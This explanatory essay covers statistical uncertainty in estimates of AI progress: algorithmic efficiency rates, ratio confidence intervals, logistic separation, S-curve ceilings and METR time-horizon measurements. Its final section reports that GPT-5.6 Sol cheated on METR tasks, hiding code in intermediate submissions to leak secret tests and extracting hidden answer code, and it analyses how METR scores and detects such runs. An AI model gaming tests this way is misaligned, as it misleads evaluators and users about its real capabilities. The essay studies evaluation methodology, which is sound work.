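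To see how much this estimate should change our minds, we can combine it with an earlier one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) summarises an analysis of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the compute requirement halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is 2.7× a year, with an interval from 1.8× to 6.3×. As a rough calculation, we can treat this as the prior and the range of 1.3× to 50× as a 95% interval for the new estimate. The prior then has a standard deviation of about 0.47 doublings, and the new estimate has a standard error of 1.34. The new estimate therefore gets a weight of 0.11, which moves the best guess only from 2.7× to 2.9×.

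However, Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, an essay by Ho, gives a much wider interval for the earlier analysis, from 1.5× to 64×, after an update to its data. With that prior, the weight is 0.51 and the best guess moves to about 4.1×, though the bell-curve formula is only approximate here because the interval is lopsided. The estimate of 6× is therefore quite useful if we accept the updated interval, but it adds almost nothing if we trust the original.

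### Catching up

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher (2025) arrived at much higher figures, but for a different quantity. Scher estimated how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after somebody has already reached it. Developers who are catching up can copy known methods or use *distillation*, which means training a small system on the outputs of a larger one. Ho and colleagues' main analysis excluded systems known to be distilled.

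Scher took capability scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks. At each of several score levels, he plotted the systems that reached the level with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute. The median slope corresponds to a 16× fall in compute a year, and an average with subjective weights to about 60×. These two figures summarise the same 12 slopes, which run from 2.1× to about 30,000×, so the range between them is not a confidence interval. Scher's overall estimate is 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

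Each line rests on two to eight systems, some released within weeks of each other. Ho and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. Extended to a full year, that would be a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million. The method also favors systems whose compute has been underestimated, because it selects the lowest recorded figure and outsiders often have to estimate the compute. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year because a couple of those estimates were wrong.

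A critic in the comments argued that such a wide spread of slopes showed that the method was unreliable. Scher replied that even the lower end was generally above the 3× he had previously believed. Both points are reasonable, since the slopes are too scattered to distinguish 16× from 60×, but 11 of the 12 are above 3×. Their forecasts for September 2026 were close. Scher expected that developers could match a DeepSeek system from a year earlier with a twentieth of its training compute, and the critic expected about a thirteenth.

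Much of the gap between 6× and 60× comes from measuring different quantities and averaging them differently. When Ho and colleagues used a method like Scher's, they got a median of 10×, with results from 2× to 400× depending on the capability level. Narrower definitions give lower figures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3× a year from the falling price of running openly available systems, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates about 1.6× a year when data and system size are held fixed.

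### Precise estimates that may be biased

A narrow interval wouldn't settle the matter. Ho and colleagues tried several other methods on their own data.

| Method | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from three families, most capable systems | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| k from three families, systems with the best algorithms | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| k from all systems, systems with the best algorithms | 3.5× | 2.6× to 4.8× |
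| Regression of capability on compute and date together | 20× | 7× to 40× |

The method with the narrowest interval has a known bias. Newer systems tend to have both more compute and better algorithms. Fitting a line through all systems therefore attributes to compute some of the improvement that came from algorithms, which makes k too high and the yearly gain too low. The interval is narrow only because the method uses many more systems. The regression on compute and date is meant to separate the two causes, but this is difficult because they rose together. Its interval doesn't overlap with the narrow one, so if both methods estimate the same quantity, at least one interval misses the true value.

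All four methods also assume that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Epoch AI's essay describes experiments that compared a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called an LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at a scale of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes that the usual statistical model is misspecified because the savings vary with scale. If so, part of the measured yearly gain came from developers using more compute, and there may be no single rate to estimate.

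Developers also differ in the quality of their algorithms. According to Ho's essay, the economist Parker Whitfill argued that ignoring these differences could have made the growth rate in one of Ho's papers as much as nine times too high. Ho also notes that all the estimates miss some of the gains from *post-training*, the later stage of training that produces reasoning systems. His best guess is now 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, though he adds that it might change from day to day.

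### What a range of 1× to 50× can answer

The range excludes zero progress, though its lower end is close to it. Other evidence also points to progress. Ho's essay reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

The range of 1.3× to 50× a year for algorithms can't show whether algorithms or compute contribute more to progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of training compute for the largest systems at about 5× a year, which is near the middle of that range on a log scale. Forecasters often multiply the two growth rates to get the growth of *effective compute*, the amount of compute the old algorithms would have needed for the same results. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the estimate of 6× for algorithms without its range and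 arrives at about 10× a year for effective compute, which it calls conservative. Multiplying its figure of 4× a year for training compute by the full range would give anything from about 5× to 200×.

Some laws apply only to AI systems trained with more than a certain amount of compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that regulators will have to lower these thresholds as algorithms improve, and that small, unmonitored computer clusters could eventually be enough to train dangerous systems. Scher's quantity is the relevant one because the concern is that others will reach a capability that already exists. The table shows how long the compute requirement would take to fall a hundredfold.

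| Yearly gain | Time for a hundredfold reduction |
|---|---|
| 2× | 6.6 years |
| 20× | 1.5 years |
| 200× | 10 months |

A regulator can't use these figures to schedule the next revision. But even at 2× a year, the requirement would fall about a thousandfold in ten years, so a threshold meant to cover the same capabilities for a decade would fail. Although Scher's interval spans a factor of 100, it is enough to rule out that policy unless the true rate is below its lower limit.

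The uncertainty matters more for the debate over whether AI systems that automate AI research could improve themselves faster and faster without more training compute. In the usual theory, this depends on how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If that number is above 1, the feedback sustains itself. For a given growth in research effort, the number is proportional to how many times efficiency doubles each year. If a rate of 3× a year implied a value of 1, then 1.3× would imply 0.24 and 50× would imply 3.6. We therefore can't tell from the estimate which side of the threshold we are on, even before we allow for the share of past gains that came from using more compute.

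## Why do some estimates have no finite upper limit?

Sometimes the data rule out small values of a quantity but not large ones, so a valid 95% interval extends to infinity. This can happen with doubling times, the horizon of an AI system that never fails, and the ceiling of a growth curve. Statistical software often prints a finite range even in these cases.

### Dividing by a number that may be zero

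A doubling time in years is one divided by the growth rate in doublings a year. Suppose a forecaster estimates growth at 2 doublings a year, with a standard error of 1.2. The estimated doubling time is 6 months, and the 95% interval for growth runs from −0.35 to 4.35 doublings a year. Growth of 4.35 gives a doubling time of 2.8 months, while growth just above zero gives one of centuries. At −0.35, the quantity halves every 2.8 years. The data are therefore consistent with any doubling time of 2.8 months or longer, with no growth, and with a slow decline.

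The usual shortcut, the *delta method*, treats the curve 1/x as a straight line near the estimate. A small error e in a growth rate g then changes 1/g by about −e/g², so the doubling time has a standard error of 1.2/2² = 0.3 years. The interval, from −1.1 to 13.1 months, is finite but makes little sense. It excludes a doubling time of two years, or 0.5 doublings a year, which is only 1.25 standard errors from the estimated growth rate, but includes a doubling time of one month, or 12 doublings a year, which is more than 8 standard errors away.

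*Fieller's method*, which the statistician Edgar Fieller developed in the 1930s and 1940s, handles ratios correctly. Let x and y be the estimates of the denominator and numerator, with standard errors s_x and s_y and covariance s_xy, and let r be the true ratio. Then y − rx averages zero over repeated samples. Fieller's 95% set contains every r for which

(y − rx)² ≤ 1.96² × (s_y² − 2r s_xy + r² s_x²).

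The last bracket is the variance of y − rx. If the errors are normally distributed with known variances, the true ratio satisfies this condition in exactly 95% of samples. For the doubling time, y is 1 and has no error, and the condition gives the set described above.

The condition is quadratic in r, so its solutions can form an ordinary interval, everything outside an interval, or all numbers. They form an ordinary interval only if the denominator is significantly different from zero (Franz 2007, *Ratios*). The next table shows results for a forecaster who wants to know how many times as fast developer A's systems are improving as developer B's. The estimates of the two growth rates have independent errors, each with a standard error of 1.2.

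| A's growth | B's growth | 95% set for A's growth divided by B's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | −0.1 to 1.6 |
| 4 | 2 | Everything except −11.1 to 0.6 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | Everything |

The second set contains the reciprocals of the first, so the forecaster could get a finite interval from those data by estimating how fast B is improving relative to A. In the third row, both growth rates may be zero, so the ratio could be anything.

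von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, show the same thing with a picture. If x is plotted horizontally and y vertically, the ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to the point (x, y). Around that point they draw an ellipse that extends 1.96 standard errors each way along both axes. Fieller's set contains the slopes of all lines through the origin that touch the ellipse. If the ellipse reaches the vertical axis, one of those lines is vertical and has an infinite slope. If the ellipse contains the origin, every line touches it.

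### Why no other formula avoids the problem

Gleser and Hwang (1987), in *The Nonexistence of 100(1-α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter*, proved that in problems of this kind no confidence interval can have both a finite average length and a guaranteed coverage (the lowest coverage across all possible true values) above zero. Their theorem also applies to most regressions with noise in the explanatory variable, which causes regression dilution.

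Moss (2019), in *Infinite Diameter Confidence Sets in Hedges' Publication Bias Model*, states a later version of this result. Every valid procedure sometimes gives an infinitely wide confidence set when three conditions hold: some series of possible true values grows without limit, the data they produce look more and more like data from some limiting case, and any data that can occur in the limiting case are also possible for every other true value.

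As growth approaches zero, the doubling time rises without limit. Growth rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 doublings a year mean doubling times of 10, 100 and 1,000 years, and a 95% procedure has to include each of these in 95% of samples when it is the true value. But with a standard error of 1.2, data from such slow growth look almost the same as data from no growth. So when there is no growth, the procedure has to include 1,000 years in about 95% of samples, and the same is true of a million years or any longer time. It can only do this if about 95% of its confidence sets have no upper limit. A sample that looks like no growth can also occur by chance when growth is fast, so the procedure must sometimes give a set with no upper limit then too.

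Fieller's set is unbounded less often when the data are more precise. If true growth is 2 doublings a year, the set is unbounded in about 62% of samples with a standard error of 1.2, in 2% with a standard error of 0.5, and in about one in 800,000 with a standard error of 0.3.

Intervals that are always finite can have coverage (the probability of containing the true value) far below their stated level. With a standard error of 1.2, the delta method's 95% interval contains the true doubling time 87% of the time if it is 6 months, 32% if it is 10 years and 10% if it is 100 years. *Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics with Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models* (Dufour, 1997) shows that correcting the standard errors can't solve this, because no interval that is always finite can guarantee coverage above zero. *Existence and nonexistence theorems of finite diameter sequential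 confidence regions* (Hwang and Liu, 1992) notes that, for regressions with noise in the explanatory variable, this is true of any fixed sample size, however large.

Tsao (1998) showed that publishing a Fieller interval only when it is finite can also reduce the guaranteed coverage to zero. If the true doubling time is 10 years and the standard error is 1.2, only 5% of samples give a finite interval, and only about a tenth of those intervals contain the true value. This is because the interval is finite only when the estimated growth differs significantly from zero, which here requires an estimate much faster than the true growth or a rapid decline.

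The ordinary bootstrap also fails. If the resampled growth rates follow a bell curve around 2 with a standard deviation of 1.2, the middle 95% of the resampled doubling times run from −2.5 to 3.9 years. This is almost the reverse of the correct set, because it includes doubling times of a few days and leaves out very slow growth. Franz recommends a version by Hwang that resamples the standardised value of y − rx and then solves Fieller's inequality, so it can return an infinite set. Some software returns no interval. In *Wald Ratio standard error* (explodecomputer, 2025), a program for Fieller's method stopped with an error because the interval was unbounded.

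*On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) points out that the problem disappears if the denominator is known to stay at least a fixed distance from zero. A forecaster who knows that growth is at least half a doubling a year also knows that the doubling time is at most two years, but that limit comes from prior knowledge, not from the data. Reporting the growth rate itself is often simpler. Its interval, from −0.35 to 4.35, is finite and contains the same information.

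### An AI system that passes everything

METR models the chance that an AI system passes a task as 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where t is how long the task takes people, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. Suppose a system passes 20 unrelated tasks that each take people 8 hours. With a slope of 1, a horizon of 80 hours gives a 91% chance of passing each task, and a horizon of 800 hours gives 99%. A longer horizon always makes 20 passes more probable, so maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate of the horizon.

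The data do set a lower limit, but it depends on the slope. With a slope of 1, a system with a horizon of 50 hours would pass all 20 tasks only about 5% of the time, so a shorter horizon is implausible. With a slope of 0.6, the limit rises to 167 hours. If the slope is unknown, even a horizon of 9 hours is possible, because a steep enough curve would make such a system almost certain to succeed on 8-hour tasks.

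The estimated slope has no finite upper limit when a system passes every task up to some length and fails every longer one. Suppose a system passes tasks of 15 minutes, 30 minutes, 1 hour and 2 hours and fails tasks of 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours. If its 50% horizon is 2 hours 50 minutes, midway between 2 and 4 hours on a log scale, it would produce exactly these results 11% of the time with a slope of 1, 49% with a slope of 3 and 94% with a slope of 10. A steeper slope always fits better, so the best fit is a vertical drop, which can lie anywhere between 2 and 4 hours. The fitted 80% and 50% horizons are then the same, although eight results are poor evidence that the true ones are.

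Statisticians call this *separation*. Albert and Anderson proved in 1984 that logistic regression has finite estimates for all its parameters only if the successes and failures overlap, as Kosmidis and Firth recount in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (2018). Overlap at a single length is not enough. If the system also passed one 4-hour task, the slope would still be infinite, and the horizon would be exactly 4 hours. *Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models* (2019) adds that other parameters often stay finite and usable, as the horizon roughly does here.

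*An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence* attributes separation mainly to strong effects and too little information. *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024) found complete separation in 18% of simulated samples with 49 observations, 3% of those with 98, and none of those with 490.

Software may report a finite estimate without warning when the correct one is infinite. Kosmidis and Firth fitted a logistic model of team strength to 262 basketball games from the 2014–15 season, when the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games. The program reported the 76ers' strength relative to the San Antonio Spurs as −19.24, with a standard error of 844.97 and no error message. The correct estimate was minus infinity, with an infinite standard error. Taken literally, the output showed no significant difference between the 76ers and the Spurs, who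 had won 13 of 17 games. *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model‐Based Regression Standardization* explains that the finite numbers in such cases depend on when the program stops searching.

The bootstrap can't give a finite upper limit for a perfect record, and even a few failures may not be enough to produce one. If there is only one failure, about 37% of resamples leave it out, and with a fixed slope the horizon estimated from those resamples is infinite. With three failures, about 5% of resamples leave out all of them, so the upper limit of a 95% bootstrap interval is still infinite, but it becomes finite with four failures.

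### What a penalty or prior supplies

One common remedy is a penalty Firth proposed in 1993. It adds half the logarithm of a measure of how informative the data would be at given parameter values. Kosmidis and Firth proved that this measure falls to zero as any parameter goes to infinity, so the penalised estimates are always finite.

If the slope is fixed, the penalty has the same effect as adding half a pass and half a failure to the 20 passes. With a slope of 1, the horizon becomes 8 × 20.5/0.5 = 328 hours. Adding a whole pass and a whole failure would give 168 hours, and changing the slope to 0.6 would raise the estimate from 328 hours to about 3,900. All three estimates use the same data, which set only a lower limit on the horizon.

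Kosmidis and Firth also warn about the confidence intervals. No result can be better than 20 passes out of 20, so the interval for that result has the highest upper limit the method can give. If a system's true horizon is above that limit, no interval from the method will contain it.

*A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues, 2008) proposes a prior based on experience with real data. It assumes that a two-standard-deviation increase in an explanatory variable rarely changes the log-odds by more than 5, which is enough to move a probability from 1% to 50%. For the system with four passes and four failures, this default prior gives a slope of about 1.4 and an 80% horizon of about an hour. A prior twice as wide gives a slope of about 1.9 and an 80% horizon of about 80 minutes. Both slopes are more sensible than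 an infinite one, but choosing between them requires knowledge of other AI systems.

A penalty also has to act on the parameter that would otherwise grow without limit. The penalty METR applied until March 2026 acted only on the slope. It would have kept the slope finite for the system with four passes and four failures, but it would not have kept the horizon finite for a system that passed everything, because a nearly flat curve with an enormous horizon would have incurred almost no penalty.

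### The ceiling of an S-curve

In other problems a finite best estimate exists, but very different values fit almost as well. Statisticians call this *weak identification*. The ceiling of an S-curve is a common example. Let

y = L/(1 + e^(−g(t − m))),

where L is the ceiling, g the growth rate and m the midpoint, at which y reaches half its ceiling. Long before the midpoint, y is approximately Le^(−gm) × e^(gt), which is exponential growth. The ceiling and the midpoint affect this early part only through the product Le^(−gm). Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later therefore leaves the early curve almost unchanged.

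The table shows three curves that start at about 1 and at first double every year.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.85 | 3.98 | 4 |
| 3 | 7.41 | 7.94 | 8 |
| 6 | 39 | 60 | 64 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 | 1,024 |

By year 3, the first curve is 7% below the last. But a forecaster doesn't know the growth rate in advance, and an exponential that grows by 96% a year instead of 100% stays within 1% of the first curve over all four early points. Detecting the ceiling from those points would require measurement errors smaller than 1%. With ordinary noise, a valid interval for the ceiling has a lower limit but no finite upper limit.

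Studies of epidemics have had the same problem. *Logistic equation and COVID-19* (2020) notes that an epidemic's peak can be estimated from the data only once they have stopped following an exponential curve. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* studied Zika outbreaks in Brazil and found that the projected total number of cases stabilized only when the data extended slightly past the turning point. Mosquitoes become scarce there from May each year, so the turning point probably came before then. Using this outside knowledge to fix the turning point's date made the projections converge.

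Cook (2025) found in *Trying to fit a logistic curve* that fitting only points before the midpoint can fail completely or give very wide errors, and that a few points spread along the whole curve are better than many at one end. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* gives a rule of thumb for the errors, based on about 35,000 simulated fits, but it applies only to data that cover at least half of the curve's range.

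If the curve really is logistic and the forecaster knows its ceiling, such as 100% on a test, early data can determine the midpoint. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) warns that choosing a convenient formula can produce "spurious certainty". If the first users of a new technology differ from everyone else, for instance, their behaviour doesn't show how many people will eventually adopt it. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four growth curves fit METR's past time horizons equally well but give very different forecasts.

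### Averages that never settle

The standard error of an average falls with the square root of the sample size only if the variance is finite. The standard counterexample is the *Cauchy distribution*, which describes the ratio of two independent bell-curve errors of equal spread. It looks like a bell curve with much heavier tails and has neither a mean nor a variance. Franz notes that the average of any number of Cauchy values has the same distribution as a single value. If half of all single values lie between −1 and 1, so do half of all averages of 10,000 values.

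Noisy doubling times behave in much the same way. If the forecaster with the growth rate of 2 and the standard error of 1.2 repeats the measurement many times, about one in 600 results will be a doubling or halving time longer than 100 years, and about one in 6,000 will be longer than 1,000 years. Values ten times as extreme are a tenth as common, so averaging the doubling times over a larger sample doesn't help, because the sample keeps including values extreme enough to shift the average. Averaging the growth rates first and then taking the reciprocal avoids this.

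Any finite sample has a finite standard deviation, so software will print a standard error of the mean for Cauchy data too. That standard error doesn't shrink reliably as the sample grows, because the largest values grow as well. The bootstrap is also unreliable, since no resample can contain a value more extreme than those already observed. The sample median does converge, with a standard error of about 0.16 for 100 values from a Cauchy distribution with half its probability between −1 and 1.

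Even a sample with no extreme values is weak evidence about the mean if nothing limits the tails of the distribution. Suppose one value in 10,000 is 100 million and the rest average zero. The true mean is 10,000, but 99% of samples of 100 contain none of the huge values. Moss describes a more general result by Bahadur and Savage from 1956, which shows that without some restriction on the tails, every valid confidence interval for a mean must sometimes be infinite. A known upper limit on the variance removes the problem. If the standard deviation is at most σ, the sample average plus or minus 4.5σ/√n covers the true mean at least 95% of the time, whatever the shape of the distribution.

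### The error in the standard error

A bell curve has a finite variance, but a small sample gives a poor estimate of it. If s is the standard deviation of n independent observations from a bell curve, calculated with n − 1 in the denominator, and σ is the true value, then (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For n = 5, the middle 95% of that distribution runs from 0.48 to 11.14, so the 95% confidence interval for σ runs from √(4/11.14) ≈ 0.6 to √(4/0.48) ≈ 2.9 times s.

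| Observations | Lower limit for σ/s | Upper limit for σ/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 1.2 |

A single observation has no scatter, so it gives no upper limit. The bootstrap doesn't help with very small samples. Five observations have only 126 different resamples, none of which has a wider range than the original five. The bootstrap's standard error for the average is also typically about 11% smaller than the usual formula's.

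Because s is uncertain, an interval of 1.96 standard errors around the average of five observations covers the true mean only 88% of the time. The t-distribution corrects for this by replacing 1.96 with 2.78. The correction is larger for a straight line, because estimating its height and slope uses up two of the observations. Suppose a line fitted to five points gives a growth rate of 2 doublings a year with a standard error of 0.8. With a multiplier of 1.96, the lower limit for growth is 0.43 doublings a year, so the doubling time is at most 2.3 years. The correct multiplier for a line fitted to five points is 3.18, which reduces the lower limit for growth to −0.5. The interval then includes zero growth, so the doubling time has no upper limit.

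## What happened when the strongest AI systems outran the test tasks?

METR can put an upper limit on an AI system's time horizon only if the system fails enough of the long tasks. Between December 2025 and June 2026, the strongest systems began to pass many of METR's longest tasks. The upper ends of the 95% intervals for their time horizons rose from 20 hours to 66 hours and then, in one version of an analysis, to 11,400 hours.

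### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

METR's original suite of 170 tasks, which it used until January 2026, had few tasks between one and four hours long, the range where the best systems' horizons mostly fell in 2025. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, counted only 14 such tasks and argued that this was far too few to support conclusions about when advanced AI would arrive or which developer was ahead.

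METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes, even though the model succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. The estimate was that low because the model failed every task between two and four hours. The suite had only six tasks of that length, and most were cybersecurity contests, so a weakness in cybersecurity may have looked like a weakness on long tasks.

METR's logistic curve also uses tasks of other lengths, and we can work out how much they help. Suppose that each task counts as one pass (S = 1) or failure (S = 0), and that the slope β is known. A small change in log h changes a task's log-likelihood by β(S − p) times that change, where p is the predicted chance of success. The variance of β(S − p) is β²p(1 − p), which statisticians call the *information* in the task. Information from independent tasks adds up, and the standard error is one over the square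 root of the total:

standard error of log h ≈ 1/(β√(sum of p(1 − p))).

A task is most informative when the system's chance of success, p, is 50%, which makes p(1 − p) equal to 0.25. For a system with a horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 1, p(1 − p) is 0.16 for a task of 30 minutes or 8 hours, but only 0.008 for a one-minute task. About 30 one-minute tasks therefore provide as much information as one two-hour task.

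If the system had a 50% chance of success on each of the 14 tasks, those tasks alone would give a standard error of 1/√3.5 ≈ 0.53, and the 95% interval would extend by a factor of almost 3 in each direction. METR's interval for GPT-5 on this suite extended by a factor of about 2, from 68 to 281 minutes around an estimate of 138. The other tasks clearly helped, so the objection overstates how little data METR had. But they help only to the extent that the logistic curve has the right shape. A commenter on the post estimated success at each length using only tasks of similar length, and found somewhat wider intervals but much the same trend.

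In a reply to the post *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a co-author of METR's 2025 paper wrote that they had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars, because good tasks are expensive. METR had already spent more than $150,000 on timing people. The contributor had tried using only the 32 fully private tasks, which the co-author expected to widen the error bars by a factor of about √(170/32) ≈ 2.3.

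Whether error bars are acceptable depends on how people use the estimates. Another METR researcher in that discussion was most confident that horizons were growing exponentially, less confident in the doubling time, and least confident in the exact horizon of any system. Readers who used the chart to rank new releases were relying on the exact horizons. In December, one of the METR paper's authors agreed that the limited number and distribution of tasks was one of the main reasons people read too much into time horizons.

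The December post also warned that developers could raise their scores, even unintentionally, by training on similar tasks, since descriptions of the tasks are public. METR's intervals would not reflect this bias.

### Claude Opus 4.5

METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025. The model's estimated horizon on the original suite was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The suite had only 14 tasks of 8 hours or more, so there were few failures to limit how high the estimate could go. When METR republished the same estimate in January, the interval's lower limit was one minute higher and its upper limit 43 minutes higher, probably because of randomness in the bootstrap.

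In a comment on the December post, another reader noted that Opus 4.5 had scored about 75% on the whole suite, GPT-5 about 70% and OpenAI's o3 about 66%. Yet Opus 4.5 had about twice GPT-5's horizon and three times o3's. If all 170 tasks counted equally, the gap between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 would be only eight or nine tasks.

Time Horizon 1.1, the enlarged suite of January 2026, had 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. On this suite Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, and the upper limit of its interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But the new tasks also changed other systems' horizons. GPT-5's rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. If so, the two suites measure slightly different quantities, and part of the change in each estimate comes from that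 difference rather than from error.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the 16-hour limit

The improvement was short-lived. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as "now nearly saturated". METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February and corrected its curve-fitting mistake on 3 March. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported the model's corrected horizon as 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. In an interview with Lee, Joel Becker of METR recalled an estimate of about 14.5 hours, probably the figure from before the correction.

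The upper limit of 66 hours is more than twice the length of the longest task, about 30 hours. With a slope of 0.6, close to that of METR's curve for Opus 4.6, the predicted success rate is 37% on a 30-hour task and falls to 20% at about 120 hours. By this curve, the suite therefore had no tasks that were very hard for Opus 4.6, and other reasonable curves gave different horizons. Becker said that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate of 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20.

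Lee contrasts this with ordinary benchmarks. On MMLU, the test of general knowledge, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, and leading systems have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. Their scores bunch together near the maximum, whereas time horizons spread out. The reason is in the formula for the horizon. If all tasks have length t and the slope is 1, the success curve gives

horizon = t × p/(1 − p).

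Raising the success rate from 50% to 55% multiplies the horizon by 1.2, but raising it from 90% to 95% multiplies it by 2.1. An error of the same size in the success rate therefore changes the horizon estimate more at 90% than at 50%.

On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker. It also added a notice, which is still there, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report by the news site The Decoder, METR estimated the model's time horizon at "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long, and another 26 were between 8 and 16 hours.

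| AI system | Task suite and analysis | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Width of interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original suite, December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 3.5 doublings |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Time Horizon 1.1, before the March correction | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 2.1 doublings |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Time Horizon 1.1, after the March correction | 12 h | 5 h to 66 h | 3.7 doublings |
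| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | Time Horizon 1.1, after the March correction | At least 16 h | 8.5 h to 55 h | 2.7 doublings |

METR says "at least 16 hours" because it is reluctant to give an exact figure above the range its tasks can support. The 16 hours is not the statistical lower limit, which is 8.5 hours.

The interval for Mythos Preview is narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, although METR trusts the Mythos Preview measurement less. A steeper fitted curve could cause this, since the standard error is inversely proportional to the slope, β. With the same information from p(1 − p), a slope of 0.9 instead of 0.6 would make the interval a third narrower on a log scale. Neither interval accounts for error in the curve's shape beyond the longest tasks.

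A simplified example shows how little five tasks can establish. Suppose the tasks are unrelated, each takes 20 hours and the slope is 1. If a system passes three of them, the exact 95% interval for its success rate runs from 15% to 95%, which implies a horizon between about 3 and 360 hours. If it passes all five, the interval for the horizon has no upper limit, as with any perfect record. Shorter tasks can narrow the range, but mostly because the curve's shape is assumed.

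### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its public release and found that it cheated more often than any public system METR had tested with its standard software for running AI agents. METR counts it as cheating when a system exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

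METR usually counts such runs as failures. It also calculated what would happen if it counted them as successes or dropped them.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not published |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that the first figure is roughly level with Opus 4.6's and below Mythos Preview's. The last figure equals nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities.

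The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours comes from how cheating is scored, not from sampling error. Suppose a system attempts ten 16-hour tasks once each. It solves three honestly, fails one honestly and cheats on six. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 90% if it counts as success and 75% if the tester drops the six runs. With a slope of 1, these rates give horizons of about 7, 144 and 48 hours. A thousand tasks with the same proportions would give the same three horizons, each with a narrower interval.

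The scoring rules estimate different quantities. Counting cheating as failure measures the task length at which Sol completes half of tasks within the rules, given how often it cheats. This is close to what a user needs to know if cheating ruins the work. Counting cheating as success measures what Sol can get past the automatic scoring by any means. But the time a human needs is a poor measure of difficulty here, because finding a leaked answer may be no harder on a 20-hour task than on a 20-minute one.

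METR was mainly testing capability, so it would also want to know how Sol would perform if it couldn't cheat. In the example, nobody knows how many of the six tasks the system could have solved honestly, so its honest success rate could be anywhere from 30% (none of them) to 90% (all of them).

Dropping the runs in which the system cheated assumes that it would otherwise have done as well on those tasks as on the others. If it tends to cheat when it is stuck, the dropped runs are mostly on tasks it would have failed, and the estimated horizon is too long. If it cheats whenever it finds a loophole, however easy the task, the bias may be small.

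Dropping runs also increases the sampling error. In the example, an exact 95% interval for three passes in ten tasks corresponds to a horizon between about 1 and 30 hours. For three passes in four tasks, the range is about 4 to 2,500 hours. Something similar happened with Sol, for which METR was left with no data on several long tasks that would have been especially informative.

Undetected cheating is a further source of error. METR uses AI systems, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. Any cheating this process misses counts as an honest success and raises even the estimate of 11.3 hours. METR also believes the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a system cheats, so the same system could get a different horizon with different instructions.

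### How far should the widest interval move a forecast?

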